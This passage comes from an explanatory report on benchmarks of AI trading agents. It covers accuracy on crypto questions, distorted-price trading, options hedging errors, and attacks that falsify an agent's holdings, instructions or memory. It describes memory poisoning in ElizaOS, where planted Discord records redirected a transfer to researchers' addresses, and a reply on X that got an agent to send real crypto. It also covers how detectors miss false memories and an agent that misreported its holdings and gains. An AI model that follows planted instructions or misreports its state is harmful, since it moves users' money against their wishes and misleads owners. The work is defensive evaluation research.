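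Dai and colleagues do not report pass^5, but their other results limit what it can be. GPT-5 won the majority vote on 120 questions, which include every question it answered correctly all five times, so its pass^5 is at most 67.4 percent. A lower limit can be calculated by assuming that 70.2 percent was its average over the five runs, or 625 correct answers in total. GPT-5 solved 17 questions at least once but lost the vote on them, so it answered each correctly at most twice, for at most 34 correct answers. At least 591 must then come from the 120 questions it won. Four correct answers on each would give only 480, so GPT-5 must have answered at least 111 of them correctly all five times. Under this assumption, pass^5 is between 62 and 67 percent, far above the 17 percent expected from independent errors. If 70.2 percent came from a single run and GPT-5 did worse on the other four, the lower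 limit falls.

One safeguard is to ask the agent the same question several times and let it act only if the answers agree. This works if the wrong answers differ, such as five different launch counts for January. But if all five attempts copy the same outdated blog post, the answers will agree and the agent will trade on them. CAIA's scores show how often GPT-5 repeatedly failed a question, but not how often it repeated the same wrong answer.

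A majority vote normally improves accuracy when errors are scattered. When the models had tools, however, the vote scored lower than a single attempt for 13 of the 17 models, higher for three and the same for one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the errors come from fundamental failures of reasoning, not random variation. GPT-4o's results suggest that the vote itself may be part of the problem. The model scored 50.0 percent on one attempt but 30.3 percent on the vote, so on at least 35 questions its single attempt was right and its majority answer was wrong. Correct answers in slightly different words may have counted as separate votes.

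Dai and colleagues also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash "essentially guesses", because its score rises from 39.3 percent on one attempt to 62.4 percent when it gets five. This fits poorly with their claim that errors are not random. If the attempts were independent, the five-attempt score would have been about 92 percent, so Gemini's failures also recur on the same questions, though less strongly than GPT-5's. A later attempt may also succeed because the model ran a better search rather than because it guessed.

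Some newer tests measure consistency directly. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, treats consistency across repeated runs separately from correctness. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model solves in all five attempts, for spreadsheet and document tasks that a business analyst might do. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 64 percent of these tasks on one attempt and 81 percent at least once in five, but only 41 percent all five times, and it finished ninth. Claude Opus 5 also solved 64 percent on one attempt, but led on pass^5. The most common cause of failure was committing early to a wrong interpretation, which appeared in 57 percent of the failures the company classified.

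In newer results on Artificial Analysis' page for the *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5 with 62.5 percent, while Inkling 2 Small leads on single attempts with 71.3 percent. The choice of model therefore depends on whether a developer needs a correct result every time or looks only at average accuracy.

### What 67.4 percent would mean for a trade

At an accuracy of 67.4 percent, the break-even formula given earlier limits the possible loss to about 2.1 times the possible gain (0.674 / 0.326). Suppose an agent relies on GPT-5's answer to decide on a token purchase that could gain $3,000 or lose $10,000. The ratio of loss to gain is 3.3, so the agent should decline. At the human average of 80 percent, the limit would be 4, and the purchase would be acceptable. At GPT-5's accuracy without tools, the agent should risk no more than 38 cents for each dollar it could gain.

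These limits are only a rough guide, because no agent in CAIA moved money. Each task asks for an answer, and a wrong answer has no consequences in the test, although Dai and colleagues describe the tasks as involving "irreversible financial decisions". In real trading, an agent that slightly misstates the number of launches in January may still make the same trade, while one that gets a digit wrong in a payment address could lose the whole sum. A percentage of correct answers gives both errors the same weight.

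CAIA could also make agents look safer than they are, because no adversary reacted to them. The misleading posts were already on the web and were presumably meant mainly for human readers. A scammer who knew which search an agent runs before each purchase could prepare a page for that search.

### Surf, the venue and newer results

Surf, a start-up that sells an AI platform for cryptocurrency, helped create CAIA and publishes the test's code. Surf's chief executive, Ryan Li, told Fortune (2025) that popular platforms such as ChatGPT and Perplexity hallucinate about cryptocurrency far too often, costing traders millions or even billions of dollars. A test on which general models do badly clearly helps Surf sell a specialized one. That is a good reason to want independent results, especially for broad claims such as the "catastrophe" in tool selection, though it is not evidence that the scores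 are wrong. Outsiders can repeat the test using the public code.

When Surf (2025) announced a $15 million investment that December, it claimed that its model, Surf 1.0, "already tops" CAIA and outsmarts competitors "by 4x". If "4x" refers to accuracy, the comparison cannot be with GPT-5, because four times GPT-5's score would be about 270 percent with tools and 110 percent without them. Surf may have compared its system with weaker models that had no tools, or used a different measure.

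Summary pages differ on where the CAIA paper by Dai and colleagues appeared. One lists it under ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and another under AAAI 2026, a general AI conference. AAAI's program lists it as a talk on January 26, 2026, at a workshop on AI agents in financial services. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. Princeton University's list of ICML papers includes other work by one of CAIA's authors but not CAIA, which is weak evidence against the ICML label.

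Independent results for newer models are scarce. The 17 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved much since then, so 67.4 percent is probably a poor estimate of what the best agents can do now. A higher score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions are public and their answers don't change, so a newer model may have learned them in training. Dai and colleagues plan to keep replacing old questions with new ones for this reason. *CryptoBench* (Guo, 2025) likewise proposed a changing set of expert-level cryptocurrency tasks, but scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

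## TraderBench: trading on distorted prices and pricing options

CAIA's tasks end with an answer, so they don't test how an agent trades on what it believes. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents trade cryptocurrency in replays of past prices, some of which the researchers distorted. It also tests them on options, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. The distortions barely changed most agents' crypto scores, perhaps because many of the agents traded very little rather than because they resisted manipulation.

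### Four sections and about 42 tasks

The benchmark, published in March 2026, has four sections:

- **Knowledge retrieval.** The agent researches financial questions, and a language model grades the answers against a list of points.
- **Analytical reasoning.** The agent solves calculations with one correct answer, from a pool of 22 questions on topics such as bonds, currencies and portfolio theory.
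- **Options trading.** The agent works out profits, chooses strategies, calculates how sensitive an option is to market changes and manages risk.
- **Crypto trading.** The agent trades through past price histories, and its score depends on its return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown.

The samples are small. Yuan and colleagues report about 50 tasks per model, but only about 42 count toward the four scores, and just six of those are crypto tasks. Each model ran only once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

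The number of models also varies within the paper. One version of the abstract gives 12 models, seven of which score about 33 on crypto, while another gives 13, with eight scoring about 33. The detailed results list 12 models plus a variant of one of them, Qwen3-32B, that reasons longer before answering. The higher count probably includes this variant, which also scored about 33. The figures below exclude the variant.

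### Four versions of the same market

The agents trade on four versions of the price data, which are meant to get harder in sequence. The baseline is the real history. The second version adds random noise, and the third is called "meta". The last, adversarial version adds targeted false signals. For example, a sudden rise might look like the start of a trend and then reverse.

The baseline makes up 40 percent of the crypto score, the noisy version 30 percent, meta 10 percent and the adversarial version 20 percent. For Gemma3-27B, a freely downloadable Google model, this gives

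0.40 × 62.7 + 0.30 × 34.2 + 0.10 × 53.6 + 0.20 × 55.2 = 51.7.

| Model | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
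| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 | 32.6–33.4 |

Gemma has the highest weighted score, but Yuan and colleagues also consider it the easiest model to exploit, because its score changes most between versions. This reading fits poorly with the scores themselves, which fell 28.5 points under random noise but only 7.5 under targeted false signals. Exploiting an agent means steering it toward a particular mistake, which random noise doesn't do. Gemma's score under noise is also close to the 33 points of the seven lowest models, so it may have stopped trading when prices became erratic. The drop could also be bad luck, since a few poor trades can shift an average over six tasks a lot.

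The adversarial version does not seem harder than the baseline, which uses real prices. Seven of the 12 models scored higher on the adversarial version, and GPT-4o gained six points. Noise lowered the scores of ten models, though usually by less than 1.5 points. A good adversarial score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand manipulation.

### Robustness through inaction

An agent that keeps its $10,000 in cash and never trades has zero return and zero drawdown however the researchers change the prices, so its score stays the same. This is robustness through inaction, in which the agent appears to resist manipulation because it does nothing that manipulation could affect. Yuan and colleagues attribute most models' stable scores to inaction and warn that such scores could create a false sense of security.

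The paper's abstract explains the steady scores slightly differently, saying that the agents follow "fixed non-adaptive strategies". Most fixed strategies would not produce such steady scores. For example, an agent that always buys after three rises in a row would buy at different times once noise changed the prices, so its results would change too. Buying at the start and holding until the end is an exception, since it would give similar results as long as the distortions left the first and last prices roughly intact. Several models doing this would also get nearly the same score as one another.

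Counting the trades in each version would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that recognizes manipulation should trade on the real prices and hold back on the distorted ones, whereas an idle agent holds back on both. GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro probably traded, because they scored well above the group at 33. Their steady results are therefore somewhat better evidence of resistance, but all three scored within a point of each other, so they may also have shared a simple strategy.

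The break-even formula shows that doing nothing can be the right decision. But a developer who deploys an idle agent will probably soon change its instructions to make it trade, and the old score is almost useless for predicting how the more active agent would handle false prices.

Inaction may also explain why general ability predicted the crypto scores poorly. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 84.8 on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, but 33.2 on crypto. Gemma scored 20.3 on GDPVal and came first on crypto. The correlation between the two scores across the 12 models was only 0.16. Yuan and colleagues conclude that professional work and trading under attack require different abilities, but if seven of the models hardly traded, their crypto scores are weak evidence of their ability to trade.

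### Options: good at profits, poor at sensitivities

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Suppose Halden Pumps trades at $40 and a three-month call with a strike of $39 costs $3.80 per share. If Halden trades at $47 on the last day, working out the buyer's profit takes only two subtractions: the option is worth $47 minus $39, or $8 per share, and subtracting its $3.80 cost leaves $4.20.

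The models did much worse on the sensitivities, which traders call the Greeks. Delta, the most commonly used, is how much an option's price changes when the share price rises by $1. Others measure the effect of passing time or changing volatility.

| Part of the options section | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and loss | 80.0 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 93.3 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
| Choice of strategy | 65.0 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 75.0 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
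| Sensitivities | 17.8 (GPT-4o) | 53.3 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Risk management | 48.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 71.7 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

All 12 models were weakest on sensitivities. Even Grok, which did best on them, scored 35.6 points lower there than on profit and loss.

Calculating delta takes more steps than calculating a payoff. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard starting point for pricing options, the delta of a call is N(d), where

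d = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T).

S is the share price, K the strike, r the yearly interest rate, σ the yearly volatility and T the time left in years. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. With interest at 3 percent and volatility at 40 percent, Halden's three-month call has d = (0.0253 + 0.0275) / 0.2 = 0.264, which gives a delta of about 0.60. An agent can easily get the delta wrong by entering three months as T = 3 instead of 0.25, or by using monthly volatility with a yearly interest rate.

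The agents had a pricing tool for this arithmetic, but the gap between payoffs and sensitivities persisted. An agent could get the wrong delta by passing the tool the wrong inputs, which would be a calculation error. It could also make up a plausible delta without calling the tool and treat it as the tool's result, which would be a hallucination. Both errors lower the score equally, so a developer has to read the tool log to know which one to fix.

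### What a wrong delta costs

Suppose the agent has sold calls on 1,000 Halden shares. If Halden's price rises, the calls become more valuable and the agent loses money. It can offset this loss by buying Halden shares, which is called delta hedging. The number of shares needed is delta times the number of shares under option, so with a delta of 0.60, the agent should buy 600 shares.

But the agent takes delta to be 0.40 and buys only 400. It could get 0.40 by reading the delta of a put option, which gives the right to sell at the strike, and dropping the minus sign. The put with the same strike and date as Halden's call has a delta of about −0.40.

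Now Halden rises by $5.

- The calls cost the agent about 1,000 × 0.60 × $5 = $3,000.
- The shares gain 400 × $5 = $2,000.
- The agent loses about $1,000. With 600 shares it would have roughly broken even.

The full loss is somewhat larger because delta increases as the share price rises. If Halden jumps by $5 at once, the calls lose about $3,560 under the Black-Scholes model. The account would then lose about $560 with the correct hedge and about $1,560 with the agent's hedge, so the wrong delta still accounts for $1,000 of the loss. If Halden falls by $5 instead, the same mistake leaves the account $1,000 better off than the correct hedge would, so the final profit can hide this error too.

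A person who approves the agent's trades could easily miss the mistake too. Yuan and colleagues found that an agent may describe a hedging strategy correctly but get its numbers wrong, so its explanation will sound competent. The reviewer also cannot check the sensitivities against a price chart, because they come from a pricing model (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*).

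Models can still make hedging errors when they are given the correct delta. *Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) tested 13 models by having them write programs to carry out three trading strategies and comparing the output with that of a correct program. One strategy was delta hedging with the deltas supplied, and it produced the largest errors for most of the models. Some programs got the sign of delta wrong, and others hedged at the wrong times.

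When a model never produced a working program, Srivastava and colleagues gave it the error of a program that repeats its starting values, about 21,300 for the hedging strategy. Mistral Large's average error was about three times that and Qwen3 Max's about 15 times, although most or all of their programs ran. A program that runs but hedges wrongly can therefore score worse than one that crashes. GPT-5.2's average error was only about 1,370. Each model had up to three attempts per round and only the best counted, so these results are slightly generous.

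Developers can reduce such errors by having fixed software calculate the whole hedge. The software would read the position from the broker, look up the option, compute delta and return the number of shares to buy. The model could still decide whether to hedge, but it would no longer write any of the numbers in the order.

### When less information looks safer

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example of agents that appear safe because they don't act. The researchers had eight models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, trade options in replays of 2025. They then reran some tasks with three of the models, removing one kind of information at a time. In one task, the agents traded options that expired the same day.

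| Information removed | Filled orders per session | Average maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 4.4% |
| Sensitivities and price data over several time spans | 4.4 | 1.0% |
| The agent's own portfolio | 16.1 | 12.4% |

Agents had lower drawdown without the sensitivities, which Luo and colleagues attribute to reduced trading, not better control of risk. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made no trades in 23 of 24 sessions. Lower drawdown alone therefore doesn't show that agents are safer without the sensitivities.

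Hiding the portfolio also reduced trading, but drawdown nearly tripled. An agent that doesn't know what it holds may double a position it meant to close or leave a losing one open. The drawdown figures don't show whether the agents had false beliefs about their positions, which would be state hallucinations, or traded without knowing what they held. Reading the position from the broker, the repair for the phantom Halden shares, would work in both cases.

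In a separate task, agents had to hold a fixed number of shares and protect them with put options. Llama 3.3 70B's average drawdown was 6.9 percentage points lower than that of simply holding the shares, the third-best result among the eight models. But for four of the five companies, it held fewer shares than required on 58 to 246 of the 250 trading days, and at times it held none. Holding fewer shares probably accounts for some of the lower drawdown.

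More trading did not bring reliable profits either. In both short-term tasks, the median return was negative for all eight models. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent declines to trade alongside its returns and drawdowns. Adding this measure to TraderBench would show how many of the scores near 33 came from idle accounts.

### Extended thinking

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when the model reasons longer before acting. Extended thinking raised the retrieval score by 26 points but changed the crypto score by only +0.3 and the options score by −0.1. They conclude that longer reasoning helps a model combine information but not adapt to a market.

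The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison appears to use only one model, Qwen3-32B. That model scored about 33 on crypto without extended thinking, so it was probably one of the idle agents. If it still does not trade after thinking longer, its score can't change much. Testing extended thinking on a model that clearly trades would be more informative.

The options score is an average of the four parts, so larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. With extended thinking, risk management rose from 48.8 to 55.0, while sensitivities fell from 35.6 to 32.2. These changes could be due to chance, since each version ran only once.

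### When model judges disagree

A retrieval answer can be partly right, so TraderBench uses a language model to grade it. Yuan and colleagues had three leading models grade the same answers. The judges' retrieval scores differed by up to 28.8 points, more than the 26 points gained from extended thinking. The crypto scores, which a formula calculates from trading results, differed by only 0.3 points.

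Outside evidence suggests that model judges can still be useful. *PRBench* (2025), one of the two sources of TraderBench's retrieval questions, compared model judges with human experts on 101 tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two experts reached 0.59 with each other. With the experts, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each reached about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. Since experts also disagree about whether an answer makes a required point, some of the disagreement comes from the questions themselves.

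*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of finance work inside companies, used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the same answers. On one measure of accuracy, their rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.944, but GPT-5.2 gave slightly lower scores on average. Absolute scores from runs with different judges were not directly comparable.

The gap between judges matters if a developer requires agents to reach a minimum score before they may trade. If the minimum is 70, a gap of 28.8 points means the same answers could pass with a score of 85 from one judge and fail with 56 from another. The developer should therefore use the same judge for every agent and have experts check a sample of that judge's grades before choosing the minimum.

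## TradeTrap: what happens when one part of a trading agent is fed false data

TraderBench distorts only the prices given to an agent. A trading agent also relies on its instructions and a record of what it owns, and an error in that record can do far more damage than a misleading price. TradeTrap, which Yan and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in December 2025, falsifies one of these inputs at a time. In the worst case, an agent given false information about its holdings reduced $5,000 to $1,928.82 within a month.

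### One false input at a time

Each agent started with $5,000 in cash and traded about 100 shares from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies, in a historical replay of October 2025. The researchers compared runs on true data with runs in which they falsified one input and changed nothing else.

TradeTrap tested two agent designs. In an adaptive agent, the model decides which tools to call and when. In a procedural agent, software takes the model through fixed stages of analyzing each share, planning the whole portfolio, and then sending the orders.

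| Falsified input | What the agent read |
|---|---|
| News | Invented crises and technical breakthroughs, alongside true prices |
| Prices and social media posts | A crash and a recovery that never happened |
| Instructions | Its usual instructions, with the main cues for buying and selling reversed |
| Transaction history | Past sales and purchases that it had never made |
| Current holdings | The same number of shares every time, whatever it really held |

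Yan and colleagues also list trade execution as a part of the agent that could fail, but none of the five tests tampers with it. The results therefore don't show what happens when an agent mistakes a rejected order for a completed one.

In all these tests the false information comes from outside the model, so when an agent believes it, the agent is being deceived rather than hallucinating. The one possible exception occurred on the third day of false prices.

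### The phantom Apple shares

On October 22, the price tool reported that Microsoft had fallen 61 percent to $200 and Apple 60 percent to $100. The adaptive agent treated the drops as discounts. It bought five Microsoft shares for $1,000 and nine Apple shares for $900, which left $739 in cash. It also sought 31 Nvidia shares but couldn't afford them.

On October 23, the tool reported Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45, close to their prices before the invented crash. The agent calculated that it had gained about $3,029 overnight. It read speculation on social media that the recovery would not last, so it sold everything to lock in the profit. It now had $5,667.75 in cash and no shares.

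On October 24, prices were stable. The agent wrote that it had sold its Microsoft shares but still held nine Apple shares worth $2,336.22, along with $3,352.95 in cash. It decided to keep watching Apple and made no trades.

On the first two days, false prices deceived the agent, but it invented nothing. Buying and then selling would have been defensible if Microsoft really had dropped to $200 and recovered. A second source of prices would have shown that the crash was false. A real broker would have filled an ordinary order at roughly the true price, so the agent would have paid the full amount for shares it thought were 61 percent off. An order with a limit of $200 would not have gone through.

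On the third day, however, the agent's error about owning Apple shares was a state hallucination. False prices could not have caused it, and according to Yan and colleagues, the agent's trading record showed that it had sold the shares.

The account's owner could easily have missed the error by checking only the total value, because the agent's hallucinated cash and shares add up to $5,689, just $21 more than the account really contained. Checking the number of Apple shares would have revealed the error at once. The agent also reported a gain of $802.80 on Microsoft, although five shares bought at $200 and sold at $520.56 yield a gain of $1,602.80.

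The model may not have invented the Apple shares. Yan and colleagues think the rapid price changes made the agent lose track of its portfolio, but their summary of the inputs for October 24 includes the phrase "Portfolio reconciliation indicates partial holding retention". If a tool gave the agent a message saying this, the agent received false data about its holdings as well as prices, and the fault was in the bookkeeping. The tool's exact output for that day would settle the question. The case also covers only one three-day sequence, so it doesn't show how often such an agent treats sold shares as still held, or whether it would do so just as often when all the prices are true.

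The immediate effect was small. The agent left about $2,315 of its cash idle because it treated the money as already invested in Apple shares. The risk would have come later, if it had tried to sell those shares. Many brokers would reject the order, but one that allows short selling would lend the agent nine Apple shares to sell. The agent would then lose money whenever Apple's price rose, without accounting for that risk.

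### Returns with true and false inputs

Yan and colleagues report returns for the whole month in the other four tests.

| Falsified input | Adaptive, true data | Adaptive, false data | Procedural, true data | Procedural, false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Transaction history | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
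| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The adaptive agent's return with true data is higher in the first row because only that test gave it news. True news raised its return but more than doubled its volatility. False news cut its return by more than half and slightly increased its drawdown, though tests devoted to false news measure that effect more directly.

Reversed instructions changed the adaptive agent's behavior most visibly. It made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had nearly its whole account in one stock. Its maximum drawdown rose from 2.3 to 8.1 percent. The replay charged nothing for trading, which inflates the returns of an agent that trades this much. If each trade had cost $1, fees would have taken 7.8 percent of the starting capital and turned the 0.89 percent gain into a loss of about 7 percent.

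When fed the false transaction history, the adaptive agent earned about $94 instead of $390, but its volatility fell and its drawdown was only 3.4 percent. Its owner would have seen an unremarkable month and had little reason to check the records for false entries.

### How a false holding can raise the return

In the last test, the adaptive agent received false data before every decision showing that it held none of a particular share, so it kept buying more. This raised its return from 7.81 to 9.83 percent, because the market rose that month and the agent had more money invested.

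The return alone makes this look like an improvement. The Sharpe ratio fell only from 5.72 to 5.28 and maximum drawdown rose by less than one percentage point, so neither shows the failure well. Concentration shows it clearly, because the agent's largest position in a single share rose from 39 to 63 percent of the account. If that share had dropped by a fifth, the account would have lost about 12.6 percent instead of 7.8 percent. The agent took this risk without detecting it, and the owner had not chosen it.

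The procedural agent received the opposite error, a share count that never went down. Suppose the Halden agent owns 40 shares at $40 and sells them all. The next morning its ledger still shows 40 shares, so it sells 40 more, which the broker lends it. After ten sales it owes 360 shares, worth $14,400, on an account that started with $20,000. Each sale adds $1,600 to its cash, so the cash balance looks better, but the account now loses $360 for every $1 that Halden's share price rises.

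The procedural agent in TradeTrap held positions that averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account, and the account fell 92 percent from its peak before partly recovering.

Its Sharpe ratio for the month was still positive, at 1.98. This can happen because the ratio uses the average return, which can be positive when returns are extreme even if the account loses money. An account that falls by 90 percent and then rises by 285 percent has an average return of +97.5 percent, but it has lost about 61 percent of its money. A developer who ranked agents by Sharpe ratio would have put this one above the procedural agent with reversed instructions, which scored 1.22 and made a small profit.

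Even a count of wrong decisions is a poor measure of the damage. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which several agents with different roles decide together whether to buy, sell or hold. They replayed the first quarter of 2026 for four shares and bitcoin. When they gave the risk manager, which has the final say, a false order to suspend its risk controls, the system made the decision they wanted on 97.2 percent of the days when it would otherwise have decided differently. But the median change in the account's final value from one such decision was $0. Some wrong decisions have no effect, such as a decision to sell when the account holds nothing.

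A more reliable way to detect a false holding is to compare two records. Software can start from yesterday's holdings, add every confirmed purchase, subtract every confirmed sale, and stop all trading if the result differs from the holdings the agent reads. In TradeTrap, a separate log of the agent's real trades remained correct throughout, so this check would have found the mismatch after the first trade. Reading the position from the broker, as suggested earlier for phantom shares, would not be enough here if the false number came from the connection to the broker.

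### Adaptive and procedural designs

Yan and colleagues conclude that adaptive agents earn more when their information is good but overreact when it is false. They also conclude that procedural agents withstand false information better but can suffer catastrophic losses when the record of their own holdings is wrong, because their fixed stages use that record without checking it.

The first half of this conclusion is fairly plausible. One reason for the difference is that the procedural agent had only about 21 percent of its account in shares on average, compared with 75 percent for the adaptive agent. Like the idle agents in TraderBench, it had little money exposed to a bad decision. But this explains only part of the gap. Reversed instructions reduced the adaptive agent's return by 6.9 percentage points and the procedural agent's by 0.3. Dividing each loss by the fraction of the account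 invested gives 9.3 and 1.6 points, so the procedural agent still lost much less.

The second half is much weaker, because the two agents received different errors about their holdings. The adaptive agent's data showed no shares, so it kept buying, which it could do only until its cash ran out. The procedural agent's data showed that it held shares, so it kept selling, and nothing stopped it because the replay allowed short selling. An adaptive agent with the same false data and the same permission to sell short might have lost just as much. Swapping the two errors would test this.

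The test with false transaction histories is a fairer comparison, since both agents read invented trades. It lowered the adaptive agent's result by 5.9 points and the procedural agent's by 1.2. After the same adjustment for invested money, the drops are about 8.0 and 4.8 points. If anything, this suggests the adaptive agent depends more on its records.

Fixed stages could also make an agent safer by putting a check between a decision and an order. Experiments by Na and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They replaced the trader agent's instructions with instructions to do the opposite of what the evidence supported, and the final decision changed as intended on only 14 to 18 percent of the relevant days. They suggest that the next stage, the risk manager, may have blocked many of the bad proposals, but they did not test this separately. When the risk manager received the false instructions,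 the rate was 95 to 99 percent. A checking stage that is also a language model can therefore fail in the same way as the stage it checks. A limit in ordinary software doesn't read instructions, but Wang and Saxena found no position limit outside the model in any of the seven published trading systems whose code they examined.

### A single month without trading costs

TradeTrap is better at showing how a false input spreads through an agent than at measuring how much money the agent loses as a result. The replay leaves out fees and slippage (the difference between the price an agent expects and the price it gets), and it covers one month in which the market rose. In a falling month, the adaptive agent that kept buying would probably have looked reckless, while the procedural agent that kept selling might have made a large profit.

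The annualized figures are close to meaningless because they assume that every month would go as well as the one tested. They turn the adaptive agent's 7.81 percent return for October into 149.64 percent a year, and a return of 11.59 percent into 279.58 percent.

The figures for the procedural agent are not fully consistent either. Its return on true data is 0.91 percent with volatility of 9.3 percent in two of the tests, and 0.99 percent with volatility of 5.7 percent in a third. In the test with false news, Yan and colleagues describe its return of 5.83 percent as close to the clean baseline. That is hard to reconcile with a baseline below 1 percent, but it makes sense if they meant the adaptive agent's 7.81 percent. Without a run of the procedural agent on true news, any conclusion that it resists false news is mostly guesswork. The final value of $1,928.82 is also a loss of 61.4 percent,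 not 61.0 percent.

These differences don't matter for a loss of more than half the account, but they matter a lot for the smaller effects. On $5,000, the drop from 0.91 to 0.57 percent under reversed instructions is $17, which one trade at a slightly different time could account for. The results include no measure of how much returns would vary across repeats of the same run.

Several of the tests also assume an adversary with a lot of access. Na and colleagues point out that TradeTrap's disturbances require access to the agent's tools or the software that reads its holdings, whereas anyone can publish a false story. This makes some of the attacks less likely, but an ordinary bug can produce the same false input. For example, software that keeps returning yesterday's holdings after a failed update would mislead an agent in the same way as the last test.

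### False memories in crypto agents

Some agents let strangers add to their memory, so an adversary doesn't always need a way into the software. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* using ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and talk to people on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million at the time.

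ElizaOS stores conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database, and the agent reads parts of this history before it acts. This can be useful, for example when a group that invests together wants its agent to remember what members decided last week. But neither ElizaOS nor the model checked who had written an entry. The researchers used Discord, a chat platform, to plant a false record of earlier conversations. When a user on X later asked the agent for a transfer, the agent sent the tokens to the researchers' address instead of the one the user had given. This happened on a test network, where tokens have no value. In a simpler experiment without a false memory, a request in a reply on X got the agent to send a small amount of real cryptocurrency.

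The agent with the phantom Apple shares and the ElizaOS agent with the false memory were both wrong about their own past. According to Yan and colleagues, the first agent's belief contradicted a correct record. The ElizaOS agent was deceived because it followed a false record. Telling a model to consult its records more carefully might help with the first kind of error but would make the second worse.

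To measure how often attacks using false memories succeed, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 cryptocurrency tasks with 685 attacks. The tasks include transfers, trades and votes on how to run a project. For the main comparison, they placed the same false instruction either in data the agent looked up or in its memory, and measured how often the agent did what the adversary wanted. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, followed the instruction 55.1 percent of the time when it came from memory, but almost never when it came from looked-up data.

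Part of this gap may come from the wording. The researchers put the instructions hidden in looked-up data inside an emphatic personal message, because that format had worked best in earlier research, but introduced the false memories with a neutral phrase. A model that has learned to distrust emphatic messages would catch them more often wherever they appeared. The 55.1 percent figure applies only when the false memory is already in storage and the agent retrieves it for the task. An adversary would first have to achieve both, so the success rate for a whole attack would be lower.

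All four models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, but they have not solved even the easier problem of resisting instructions hidden in the data they look up. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which such instructions still worked against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

### Protecting the agent's memory

Warning the model gives only partial protection. Patlan and colleagues tried one prompt that told the agent to ignore harmful instructions and another that told it to ask the user before any payment. Both worked well against instructions in data the agent had looked up but poorly against the more subtle false memories, perhaps because a false memory can make it appear that the user has already agreed.

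In the version of their paper for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, Patlan and colleagues added a test of three programs that try to detect planted instructions. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the false memories. DataSentinel, the worst, caught hardly any and raised false alarms on 40 percent of harmless tasks. The researchers think the programs miss false memories because they look for text that gives orders, and a false memory reads like a past conversation.

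Extra training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small freely downloadable model, on 2,199 cryptocurrency requests with false memories and 3,000 harmless requests. The success rate of 121 attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, or from about 103 successes to two. The model also completed slightly more of its normal tasks. The result is promising, but the test covered only single-step tasks and used the same general type of false memory as the training examples, which an adversary who knew about the training would avoid.

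*MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of false memory: entries that are openly harmful, entries that look harmless on their own but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together, and entries that have no effect until an ordinary event triggers them. Existing defenses handle the first kind reasonably well but often miss the other two. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defenses against false memories as an emerging area of research.

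For payments, a fixed list of approved addresses would be simpler and more reliable than any of these. It would have stopped the diverted transfer in ElizaOS even if the agent was still misled. Patlan and colleagues object that such a list is impractical for users who often pay new addresses, and that an adversary might find a way to change it. The first objection is weaker for an agent that only trades, since it may need to pay only a few exchanges.

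Developers can also label and audit the memory itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, recommends attaching a tamper-proof label to each entry that identifies its source and time, and regularly comparing stored memories with the blockchain. The comparison would expose an invented payment, because the blockchain would contain no matching transfer, but it would miss an invented instruction about where to send future payments, the kind of false memory that worked against ElizaOS. To guard against that, the agent needs the label and a rule that only its owner can change where the money goes.

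## Fabricated news: how often one false story produces a trade

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how an agent in a trading simulator reacts to false stories of the kind anyone can post on social media. The study covered roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. In the main test, a single false story changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for text that tried to override the agent's instructions.

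### How the test counted success

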